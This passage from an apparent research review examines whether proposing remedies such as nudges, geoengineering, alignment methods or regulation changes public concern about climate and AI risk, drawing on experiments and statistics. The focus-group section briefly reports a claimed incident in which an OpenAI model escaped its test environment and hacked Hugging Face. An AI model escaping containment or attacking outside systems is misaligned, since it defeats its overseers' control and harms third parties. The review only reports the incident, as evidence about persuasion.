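Governments can also offer voters a cheap measure that looks like a substitute for an expensive one. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) asked people to imagine that they were policymakers. The expensive measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The cheap one was a "nudge" (a policy that influences choices without forcing them) that would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

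In the first three experiments, everyone read about both policies, but only some could choose the nudge as well as the tax. The other experiments usually varied which policy people voted on first.

| Experiment | Support for the tax, with no nudge on offer or the tax first | Support for the tax, with a nudge on offer or the nudge first |
|---|---|---|
| First test, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with more people | 72% | 63% (p = 0.069) |
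| Same, with the tax's costs emphasised | 46% | 38% (p = 0.114) |
| Costly tax, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax, retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Tax or nudge first, general public | 61% | 43% |
| Tax or nudge first, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment | 70% | 60% (p = 0.064) |

Across the environmental comparisons, the nudge reduced support for the carbon tax by 0.30 standard deviations. The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies. Voting on the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge. People seem to have used the nudge, which was easy, as a reason to avoid the costly tax.

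Many of them also overestimated the nudge, typically rating it at least as effective as the tax, though the tax would cut emissions far more. In the final experiment, Hagmann and colleagues told some people, before they voted on either policy, that the nudge would have only a small effect. Support for the tax was 72% in this group, compared with 60% among people who had voted on the nudge without this information. Support for the nudge hardly differed (79% and 82%). Explaining that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes raised support for the carbon tax by about as much, to 73%.

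This effect is much larger than any drop in support that researchers have reliably found after telling people about geoengineering. One likely reason is that these participants had a choice to make. People who have just voted for a green nudge can feel that they have dealt with the problem, but reading about a distant technology doesn't give them anything to choose in place of a tax. If so, an alignment proposal should reduce support for regulation mainly when politicians or companies offer it as an alternative. The votes were hypothetical, though, and real legislators also have to answer to parties and lobbyists.

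*Let Your Choice Be Your Voice* (Flörchinger, Perino and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information about effectiveness changes which climate measures people choose. The researchers asked 1,161 Germans how to spend public money on cutting emissions, and carried out one in sixty of the choices. People could have a coal plant produce less electricity, or have the researchers cancel permits that European companies need to emit carbon dioxide. Each option nominally cut emissions by ten tons. But a coal plant that burns less frees up permits for other companies, so the coal option really saved only 4.2 tons. After learning this, people moved towards the more effective option, and the researchers found no sign that they stuck with the one they had preferred. The experiment measured which option people chose, not how much climate action they supported overall, but it gives some reason to think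 that people respond to hearing that a popular measure achieves little.

### Campaigns that succeeded

In a small test of the message "you can help to solve it", articles about citizens' comments raised hope without changing overall intentions. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, which compared 17 messages and exercises in a single experiment on 31,324 Americans. Participants then had the chance to take various kinds of climate action.

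One of the most effective messages described successful climate campaigns, including how the Sunrise Movement, an activist group, had helped to advance climate policies through the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law. The message also said that taking action would make people happier and help them connect with others, and asked them to write about such experiences. Compared with people who saw no message, those who saw this one scored 10 percentage points (0.30 standard deviations) higher on public advocacy, such as joining a climate group's mailing list or agreeing to attend a march. They scored 6 percentage points (0.16 standard deviations) higher on political advocacy, such as signing a petition.

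Follow-up experiments suggested that the message worked mainly by convincing people that they could make a difference, but the promise of good feelings also helped. Neither part worked as well alone as both did together. A message that paired frightening facts with possible solutions, the combination fear-appeal researchers usually recommend, was less effective.

Negative emotions can also lead people to act. *Climate Communications Evoking both Negative and Positive Emotions Drive Advocacy* examined the emotions these 17 messages evoked, using the same participants and a second sample of 1,986. Anger, guilt, sadness and hope all increased advocacy.

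### How much can any message do?

Messages about climate change usually have small effects. Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, pooled 76 American experiments with 76,033 participants. On average, messages and other interventions moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Support for policies was harder to change than belief in climate change. The type of message made no reliable difference, but there were too few studies of emotional messages to compare hope with fear.

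In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. As in the American megastudy, no single intervention was best on every outcome.

| Outcome | What worked best | Effect compared with no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| *Vlasceanu and colleagues* | | |
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer to people's own lives | +2.3 on a 100-point scale |
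| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6 on a 100-point scale |
| Willingness to share information online | Provoking negative emotions | +12.1% |
| Working through a dull task to plant trees | Nothing | – |
| *Goldwert and colleagues* | | |
| Public and political advocacy | Successful campaigns and the pleasure of joining in | +10 and +6 points |
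| Donating and moving money out of fossil fuels | Appeals to keep American nature pure | +6 points |
| Promising to fly less and eat less beef | Correcting beliefs about what climate change costs households | +6 points |
| Writing to a political representative | Patriotism | From 41% to about 47% of people |

Provoking negative emotions, which is close to the opposite of sending a hopeful message, did the most to make people share information but also seemed to reduce tree planting. The reduction may be partly because the longest exercises left people with less time for the planting task. Whether a campaigner would recommend a gloomy message would therefore depend on which of the two outcomes they measured.

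Newer studies partly confirm the value of the letter. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 strategies. Vote Earth Now's *What behavioral strategies motivate climate action?* (2025) reports that exercises in thinking about the future, such as writing to a child, were the most effective. But when Goldwert and colleagues included the letter as a benchmark, its effect on public advocacy was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of comparisons.

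The effects may also be short-lived. In *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation* (Fang and Innocenti, 2023), videos increased Americans' support for a carbon tax at first, but the gain had faded several months later. Goldwert and colleagues followed up with their participants after two weeks, but only a quarter responded, too few to tell whether the effects had lasted.

### What separates hope from complacency

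The message about the Sunrise Movement also reported progress, since it told people that campaigners had already won something. Yet it made people do more, while good news about global emissions motivated people less than bad news did. One plausible reason is that the Sunrise message credited ordinary people with doing things the reader could do a few minutes later, whereas news of a slowdown in global emissions gave the reader no such role. But the two experiments also used different comparison groups, and the Sunrise message included a promise of happiness and a writing exercise. Neither experiment gave two groups the same good news and varied only who had achieved it.

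In both the letter exercise and the Japanese checklist, people listed what they had done for the environment, but the letter increased support for climate policies while the checklist reduced support for a tax. In one version of the letter exercise, people also described what they still *wanted* to do, for the sake of a child who would live with the results, whereas the checklist covered only past actions. This fits the advice in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) to present small actions as steps towards a larger goal. The results may also differ because the checklist study measured support for a tax and the letter study measured support for nine policies, some of which may have seemed less costly.

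Hope may matter less than whether people think the outcome depends on human effort. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that distinguished two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt. People with "constructive" hope thought that humanity would rise to the occasion, and people with "constructive" doubt thought that most individuals were unwilling to act. People with either attitude were more willing to sign petitions, contact officials or support climate policies. People with "false" hope, who believed that nature would take care of the problem, were less engaged, as were people with "fatalistic" doubt, who believed that nobody can fight Mother Nature. Both of these beliefs imply that human effort won't affect the outcome.

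The survey can't show that these beliefs cause people to act or to give up. It is also unclear which of these beliefs trust in AI researchers would resemble. A person who expects researchers to solve alignment thinks human effort matters, but may not see any need for their own.

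## Can an unwelcome solution make people doubt the problem?

People who dislike a carbon tax can look for a cheaper substitute, as many did in the experiments with the green-energy nudge. Others may decide that climate change is too small a problem to need a tax, a reaction called solution aversion. If this reaction is common, someone who warns about AI and calls for strict laws in the same speech may fail to convince listeners who would have accepted the warning alone.

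### Carbon taxes and burglars

In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tried to explain why Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. They proposed that many Republicans object less to the science than to the remedies, because the best-known remedies involve regulation and Republicans tend to favour free markets. According to Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014), Campbell said the paper put a label on something that research on motivated reasoning had already suggested.

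Three of their four studies dealt with environmental science. In the best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then read about either regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market remedy, such as innovative green technology. According to Duke Today (2014), 55% of Republicans who read about the free-market remedy believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

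That gap is about 0.9 standard deviations, more than ten times the average effect of climate messages in the meta-analysis by Rode and colleagues. Small studies that find an effect often exaggerate it, and Campbell and Kay called for larger samples. The experiment also compared one remedy with another, so it can't show whether regulation lowered Republicans' belief in the problem or green technology raised it.

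The question about temperatures is slightly ambiguous too. People who expect a carbon tax to work should predict less warming, even if they accept that climate change is real. But Republicans were probably less confident than Democrats that the tax would work, so this ambiguity is unlikely to explain the result.

The fourth study tested whether people on the left do the same thing, using violent home break-ins as the problem and either looser or tighter gun laws as the proposed solution. People who supported gun control thought break-ins were less common when the solution was looser laws than when it was tighter ones. Campbell concluded that people of any political view deny facts that threaten their ideology. This single experiment supports the idea that liberals can do this, but it doesn't show that they do it as often as conservatives.

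### Geoengineering in place of emission limits

In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues describe a larger experiment with 2,829 people in the United States and England. Everyone read the same scientific article, which the researchers had assembled from two real ones. It reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought, so some serious damage was now unavoidable.

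Before that, each person read one of three invented news stories. In one, a scientific society responded to the article by calling for stricter emissions limits. In another, the same society called for investment in geoengineering. The third was about paying for traffic lights near new buildings. Kahan's team point out in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* that a proposal for dealing with climate change has no logical bearing on whether a study of it is valid.

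The researchers also measured people's values. "Hierarchical individualists," who are comfortable with differences in rank and want the government to leave people alone, tend to doubt environmental risks. "Egalitarian communitarians," who want more equality and collective action, tend to take these risks seriously.

| What changed | Which stories the researchers compared | Difference, in standard deviations |
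|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists' trust in the article | Geoengineering vs emission limits | +0.17 (p = 0.03) |
| Egalitarian communitarians' trust in the article | Geoengineering vs emission limits | −0.20 (p = 0.01) |
| Everyone's trust in the article | Geoengineering vs traffic lights | +0.06 (p = 0.18) |
| Everyone's perceived risk from climate change | Geoengineering vs traffic lights | +0.13 (p < 0.01) |

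The two groups were closer together after the geoengineering story than after the one about emission limits, but about half of the change came from egalitarian communitarians trusting the article less. People were about as divided after the geoengineering story as after the traffic-light story, while in the United States the call for emission limits left them more divided. So the experiment gives better evidence that an unwelcome remedy increases division than that a welcome one reduces it.

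Even the effect of emission limits was modest. Across the whole sample, a strong hierarchical individualist trusted the article about 1.4 standard deviations less than a strong egalitarian communitarian, and most of that disagreement remained whichever story people read. The remedy changed how people judged the article, but it didn't reliably change the gap between the groups in how risky they thought climate change was.

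Kahan and colleagues give a slightly different explanation from Campbell and Kay's. One person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but it can lose that person the respect of friends and colleagues, so people tend to believe what their group believes. A story about emission limits suggests that accepting the evidence means siding with critics of industry, while a story about geoengineering suggests that human ingenuity can solve the problem. The emissions story had pictures of smokestacks and a "Save the climate" banner, and the geoengineering story had pictures of futuristic machines. These pictures reinforced the associations, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the proposed solution.

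Skuce (2015) objects in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* that the geoengineering story was misinformation. It presented the technology as certain to work and as a way to spare consumers and businesses the cost of cutting emissions. In reality, removing carbon dioxide from the air is expensive, and blocking sunlight safely would require international regulation. Skuce suspects that hierarchical individualists would have liked geoengineering less if they had known this. The call for emission limits was also unrealistic because it gave a target of 175 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a level Skuce compares to the depths of the last ice age and takes to be a typing error.

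### Later tests

In September 2020, researchers adapted Campbell and Kay's design to COVID-19. They showed 438 Americans, about half of them Republicans, a one-minute video that stressed either strict government policies or market competition. Both videos ended with the forecast that 280,000 Americans would die by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own estimates of the death toll in each case.

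On average, the estimates didn't depend on the video. Conservatives expected more deaths after the market video than after the regulation video, but only when estimating deaths if people followed the guidelines. When the researchers looked at support for free markets instead of ideology, the effect appeared only in estimates of deaths if people did *not* follow the guidelines. The theory predicts an effect in all four comparisons, so finding it in two partially supports the theory. Liberals' estimates didn't change, although the market video made them less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines.

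Fairbrother's British experiment provides similar, tentative evidence. Reading about solar geoengineering had no effect on most people, but *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* reports that it raised trust in climate science among conservatives who had first answered a question about paying taxes on polluting energy. The question may have reminded them of a remedy they disliked before they read about an alternative. This result comes from a small part of the sample, so it is more likely than the main finding to be due to chance.

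*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) reports four experiments on issues that didn't yet divide liberals and conservatives. When the researchers paired such an issue with a liberal or a conservative remedy, people began to disagree along political lines about how much the problem mattered. Some played down the problem because they disliked the remedy, while others exaggerated it because they liked the remedy, which the researchers call *solution attraction*. The belief that one party can gain only at the other's expense contributed to these reactions. The experiments measured how concerning people found an issue and how much priority they thought it deserved, which is closer to worry and support for action than to an estimate of risk.

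These studies make it likely that disliking a solution can affect what people say about a problem, but they give much less reason to expect a gap as wide as 22% versus 55%. The journalist Chris Mooney, quoted in Physics Today, warned in 2014 against assuming that campaigners could end the political divide over climate by praising green technology as a free-market solution.

### Distrust and protest

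When people hear an unwelcome solution, they may reasonably suspect that the speaker is exaggerating the problem to sell it. They can therefore become more doubtful about the problem without wishful thinking.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is serious. An expert with no policy to promote would warn about it 80% of the time if it were serious and 10% of the time if it weren't, so the expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 67%. A campaigner who wants a new law anyway would give the same warning 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it weren't, so the campaigner's warning should raise the estimate only to 27%. If one group heard the expert and another heard the campaigner, their estimates would differ by 40 points, and a researcher could easily mistake the difference for solution aversion.

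Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. In experiments, people were less convinced by advice on trade or taxes when its source disagreed with them about abortion or transgender rights. In *Controversy matters*, however, advocating a remedy made a scientist more credible in some cases and less credible in one. Americans read an opinion piece in which the scientist described the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change, and either proposed nothing, called for a law to warn the public, or called for a law to mandate solutions.

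Kahan and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by stating in the news stories that the scientists who wrote the article had no connection with the society that proposed the remedies. But one of the four questions they used to measure trust in the article was whether those scientists were biased, so the measure combines doubt about the evidence with doubt about the scientists.

A solution such as a carbon tax may be unwelcome partly because of which party proposed it. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that most Republicans believed in climate change, and that Republicans and Democrats alike favoured policies from their own party. In the same research, belief in climate change was correlated with support for climate policy, especially among Republicans and independents. Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that opposing a policy could weaken people's belief in climate change,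 or that doubting climate change could weaken their support for the policy.

People may also give an answer they don't believe. Survey researchers worry about a "cheerleading effect", which *Crises and Political Polarization* (2022) describes as answering to show support for one's party. A Republican who has just read about a carbon tax may predict little warming to express opposition to the tax. Researchers could discourage this by paying people for accurate answers, especially on questions they can check later, such as the number of deaths by a certain date. Insincere answers can still have political effects because legislators read polls.

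### Relief or rejection

Reassurance and solution aversion can produce the same answer to a survey question. Suppose two people both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. One hears about the alignment method from the earlier arithmetic, thinks it could work, and lowers the estimate to 16%. The other hears about a law that would require AI developers to get a licence. This person hates the idea and doesn't expect the law to pass, but also lowers the estimate to 16%, because the danger now seems exaggerated.

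A researcher could tell the two people apart by also asking how likely a catastrophe would be if nobody did anything more about AI. The first person would still say 20%, while the second would say 16%. In the terms used earlier, reassurance lowers estimates of overall risk, and solution aversion lowers estimates of conditional risk. Evidence that the remedy works well should also reassure the first person more, but it may not reassure the second, who objects to being regulated.

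People who welcome a remedy may come to see the problem as *more* serious, an effect called solution attraction. Someone who likes the alignment method might raise their conditional estimate to 25%, the break-even point in the earlier arithmetic. An experiment that measured only their estimate of overall risk would then show no effect, even though they had changed their mind twice.

### What this predicts for AI

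If people respond to AI as they did to climate change, crime and COVID-19, a proposal's effect should depend on who hears it. The table lists predictions rather than findings.

| Remedy | Who would probably dislike it | What solution aversion predicts | What reassurance predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technical fix, such as an alignment method | Few people, mainly those who distrust AI companies | Little extra doubt about the danger | Lower overall risk among people who trust developers to use it |
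| A licensing law | People who oppose government regulation | These people doubt the danger more | Lower overall risk among people who trust regulators, if the law seems likely to pass |
| A halt to development | People who build AI, invest in it or rely on it | These people doubt the danger more | Little change, unless people expect governments to agree to a halt and enforce it |

The geoengineering story seems to have made hierarchical individualists more willing to trust the article than the emission-limits story did. An alignment proposal might have a similar advantage over a law or a halt among people who admire technology and dislike regulation.

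That advantage could disappear if the technical fix needs a law to work. A company may not want to use a method that makes its systems slower or more expensive unless its competitors have to use it too. A researcher who explains this is proposing both a method and a regulation. Listeners who would have welcomed the method may then reject the warning because of the regulation.

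## What have experiments on AI risk found?

Few researchers have tested these predictions on AI. Most experiments on AI risk vary how alarming a message is or who delivers it, and don't propose solutions. Johanna Roniger came closest to testing the effect of proposing one, in a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford later summarised on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

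### Fear, hope and a mixture of both

Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about AI risk. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors used them or if they got out of control. The fear article covered only these dangers. The hope article also described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article began with fear and ended with hope. Several of the questions came from opinion polls taken in 2023, so the participants were familiar with much weaker AI systems than today's.

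| What people rated | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk of an AI catastrophe | Rose most after the fear article, then the mixed article, then the hope article |
| Regulation of AI by a federal agency | Higher than in the control group after all three; highest after hope, but the differences between articles could be chance |
| A six-month pause in some AI development | Highest after the fear article |
| Plans to read or talk about AI risk | Slightly higher than in the control group after fear and after hope |

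Readers of the fear article were a third as likely as the control group to call the risk "extremely low", and 9% of them called it "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

Whether the hope article alarmed or reassured people depends on the comparison. Its readers rated the risk higher than people who had read nothing, presumably because they learned from it what the danger was. They rated the risk lower than the fear article's readers did, but this may be because the hope article contained less about catastrophe, rather than because it reassured them. The mixed article is a better guide because it contained both hope and fear, and its readers also rated the risk lower than the fear article's readers did. However, its writer may have spent fewer words on the danger to make room for hope.

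People also rated the level of risk as a whole, so a lower rating needn't mean complacency.

The hope article raised perceived risk the least, but its readers supported a federal AI agency at least as much as the other readers did, and possibly more. Readers who felt more fear tended to support regulation more. According to Roniger's analysis, the hope article made up for inspiring less fear at least partly because its readers thought regulation would work better and found the article more credible.

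An alignment proposal might not have this advantage. The belief that regulation would work is response efficacy for regulation specifically, and a story about a new training method gives readers no reason to think that regulators are competent. Readers might even conclude that regulators have less to do.

People who felt more hopeful supported a pause less, so hope seems to have reduced support for it. This is plausible because a pause is most attractive if nobody knows how to make AI safe and researchers need time to find out, so news of progress weakens the case for it. Progress doesn't weaken the case for a regulator in the same way, because a regulator could make companies use the new methods. But Roniger randomly assigned articles, not emotions, and people who already opposed a pause may have been more hopeful to begin with.

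One result sits awkwardly with solution aversion. Roniger told a reader of the summary that Republicans saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. The theory predicts that they would see less. (They might have seen still more if nobody had ever proposed regulation, but the survey can't show that.)

Roniger found it hard to draw firm recommendations from the study, and that caution is warranted. The study used only one article of each kind, and Roniger wrote all three. Anything peculiar to the hope article, such as a well-chosen example, would look like an effect of hope. When asked, Roniger agreed that the articles differed in more than emotion. The dissertation also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some of the significant results are flukes.

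### What 300 readers per group can show

The experiment had 1,200 people in four groups, or about 300 per group. That is enough to detect a large difference between two articles but not a small one, so the articles may not have worked equally well even though the experiment found no clear difference on regulation.

The average answer in any group depends partly on who happens to be in it. For two groups of *n* people each, the typical error in the difference between their averages is √(2/*n*) standard deviations, or about 0.082 when *n* is 300. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 times this error. But a true difference of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because chance pushes half of all estimates below it. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 errors, which makes 2.8 in total:

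smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

With 300 people per group, the smallest detectable difference is 0.23 standard deviations. Rearranging the formula shows that detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations requires 2 × (2.8/0.1)², or about 1,570 people per group.

| True difference between two articles, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it with 300 people per group | People per group for an 80% chance |
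|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 96% | 175 |
| 0.23 | 80% | 300 |
| 0.16 | 50% | 615 |
| 0.10 | 23% | 1,570 |
| 0.04 | 7% | 9,800 |

Effects near the bottom of the table are quite plausible. The average climate message in the meta-analysis by Rode and colleagues moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the earlier rough guess was that an untested alignment proposal might reassure people by 0.04. If describing efforts to reduce the risk lowered support for regulation by 0.1 standard deviations compared with a purely frightening article, an experiment the size of Roniger's would fail to detect the difference more than three times out of four. Support was highest after the hope article, so a large loss is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

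Researchers need fewer participants if they also ask about AI risk before anyone reads anything. If the earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for them removes about half of the random variation, and about 800 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1. Roniger suggested a before-and-after study as a next step.

### A project with and without safeguards

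Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, though on an unusual danger. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about AI systems with subjective experience, which can perceive and feel, and so might suffer.

In a short experiment, people imagined that it was 2034, that they worked at a technology company, and that they had come to believe its largest AI model might have subjective experience. One group read nothing more, a second read that the company had no safeguards or norms to make negative or painful experiences less likely for the AI, and a third read that the company had them. Everyone then rated their support for "this overall project" from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

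These safeguards protect the AI from pain and would not stop an AI from harming people. The "project" was the AI model itself, so a high score meant that someone was content for the company to continue. That is nearly the opposite of support for action, and people who felt reassured would score higher.

| | Safeguards not mentioned | Company has no safeguards | Company has safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
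| Public: average score | 0.04 | −0.70 | 0.25 |
| Public: share in support | 42% | 21% | 48% |
| AI researchers: average score | 0.52 | −0.60 | 0.54 |
| AI researchers: share in support | 54% | 22% | 56% |

Among the public and researchers combined, support was 1.03 points higher, or about 0.8 standard deviations, when the company had safeguards than when it had none. Most of this difference came from learning that there were no safeguards, which lowered support by 0.90 points. People who read about safeguards were not reliably more supportive than people who read nothing about them, so comparing only the two right-hand columns would overstate how reassuring safeguards are.

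One explanation is that people assume a large company has safeguards unless they hear otherwise, so they are surprised only when told it has none. Another is that two effects cancelled out. Both texts about safeguards mentioned that the AI might be in pain, which the control text did not. This could have lowered support for the project, and reading that there were safeguards could have raised it again. To separate these explanations, researchers would need another group who read that the AI might suffer but nothing about the company's response.

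If people also assume that AI companies already know how to control their systems, news of an alignment proposal could worry them, just as learning the true odds worried the overconfident listener in the earlier example.

Some evidence from Belgium suggests that general assurances about AI have little effect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an experiment in which Kleizen and colleagues gave citizens general information about ethical AI in government projects. The information did little to change their trust or their support for the projects. People's privacy concerns and their existing trust in government and AI better predicted their views.

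### Good news about AI and energy

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested good news about a more familiar worry, AI's electricity use, in a survey of 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy, for example by making buildings more efficient, and others read that training and running AI takes a great deal of power. Half of each group read a version attributed to a scientist, and the other half read one attributed to a journalist. A control group read neither message.

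| What people rated, from −100 to 100 | Control group's average | Change after good news | Change after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment (higher = better) | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 (p = 0.069) | +5.4 (p = 0.027) |

Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that good news lowered support for regulation, but the 4.2-point drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The p-values in the table are also one-sided, so they count only differences in the predicted direction. This was legitimate because the researchers had registered their predictions in advance, but the more common two-sided test would double both p-values.

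The drop did reach statistical significance among people who read the journalist's version (6.0 points, p = 0.034), but this result deserves little weight because the messenger made no reliable difference to support for regulation.

Even if the drop in support for regulation is real, it was only about 4 points, compared with an improvement of about 20 points in people's view of AI's environmental effect, and support remained well above zero. It may also be reasonable to want less regulation of an industry that does less harm than people thought.

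Good news had a much clearer effect on support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling systems, which rose by 15.4 points. People who heard that AI could help the environment were still interested in public action, but they became keener on paying for the helpful technology and perhaps slightly less keen on restricting the companies. Similarly, an encouraging report about alignment might increase support for funding safety research while reducing support for restrictions. In a survey that measured only support for restrictions, this would look like complacency.

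The comparison with alignment is loose, though, because the good news was about a benefit of AI, whereas an alignment proposal is a way to prevent a harm. The good news also focused on energy-saving technology for buildings, while the bad news was about AI in general. This may be why only the bad news changed other opinions. It made readers 10.5 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, but the good news had no reliable effect on that opinion.

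### Danger first, then specific rules

Campaigners usually present a danger and a policy together. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tried this in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they listen to it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes the script that worked best. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to a recent incident, then to possible catastrophes, and ended with six policies:

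- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI laboratories would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

In the first round, people backed these policies whether or not they worried about a future AI catastrophe. If people want incident reporting because of harm to children or threats to their jobs, a technical proposal that makes catastrophe seem less likely won't necessarily reduce support for incident reporting.

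Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly. They distrusted bureaucracy and preferred the specific policies to the idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men objected that nothing would hold China to the same rules, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals liked the policies but expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" In the terms used earlier, these liberals had response efficacy but little proxy efficacy.

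The two rounds also differed in how they tried to make catastrophe believable. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how an AI model from OpenAI had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as scaremongering.

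Engagious credits the story for the change, but it had also rewritten other parts of the script. In the new version, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. The firm gives no sample size, and no control group heard about the dangers without the policies, so the focus groups can't show whether hearing about the six policies made the dangers seem larger or smaller.

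The experiments suggest that people discount promises that sound too good. Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the opposing side, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. They also didn't believe that AI would solve its own energy problem, although Brodeur and colleagues had persuaded many people that AI could save energy. The most likely reason for the difference is that Brodeur and colleagues wrote about particular technologies, while the optimistic script made sweeping promises.

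### How far do beliefs about AI risk move?

Proposing solutions can change how risky people think AI is only if their beliefs about AI are still open to change. Those beliefs seem to be, but how much they change depends on the audience and the kind of message.

Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the Harvard talk described at the start. The average estimate of the risk of extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median rose more, from about 50% to about 70%, partly because people chose from seven broad bands and a median can move only from one band to the next.

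Estimates rose most among the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, by an average of 12 points. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among those who had heard a great deal about the subject, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

During the discussion, Kestin asked whether today's language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human data and may be better able to interpret human goals. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found this more persuasive than newcomers did, which could explain those two experts' responses. If so, this would be a rare example of an idea about alignment making the danger seem smaller, but two people are far too few to support a conclusion.

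The event had no control group, and people who have just spent an hour hearing that AI could kill everyone may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they weren't convinced.

Short written arguments moved ordinary Americans much less. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (Grace, 2024) describes a "casual little survey" that Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran while writing about such arguments for AI Impacts, a research project. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* gives the results for about 570 people. When each argument came with counterarguments, people lowered their estimate of existential risk more often than they raised it. Without counterarguments, they were slightly more likely to raise it, and the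 average increase was 1.3%.

The survey tested a counterargument rather than a proposed solution, but it shows that a short reassuring passage can outweigh a short warning. People's estimates, and how much they changed, also depended on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. If one group in an experiment used a slider and another a text box, that difference could easily hide the effect of proposing a solution.

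Stories may work better than arguments. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, who each read one story about harm from AI. Every story made people more concerned, and stories about an individual victim did so more than stories built on statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. Differences in vividness can therefore distort comparisons between dangers and remedies. If people read a story about a grieving family and then a paragraph on training methods, the danger may affect them more only because it was described more vividly.

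Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about everyday harms. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

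This method can only rank the 18 messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them, even the first or last, changed people's minds. This matters because in Roniger's experiment, articles about catastrophic risk increased support for regulation compared with no article. Campaigners can use the ranking to decide which subject to lead with if they can choose only one, but it doesn't show that people's beliefs about extinction are fixed or that talking about it is useless.

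### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have given two groups the same warning about AI and then told only one group about an alignment proposal.

One study included a technical remedy more or less by accident. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about a new technique for blocking malicious uses of AI.

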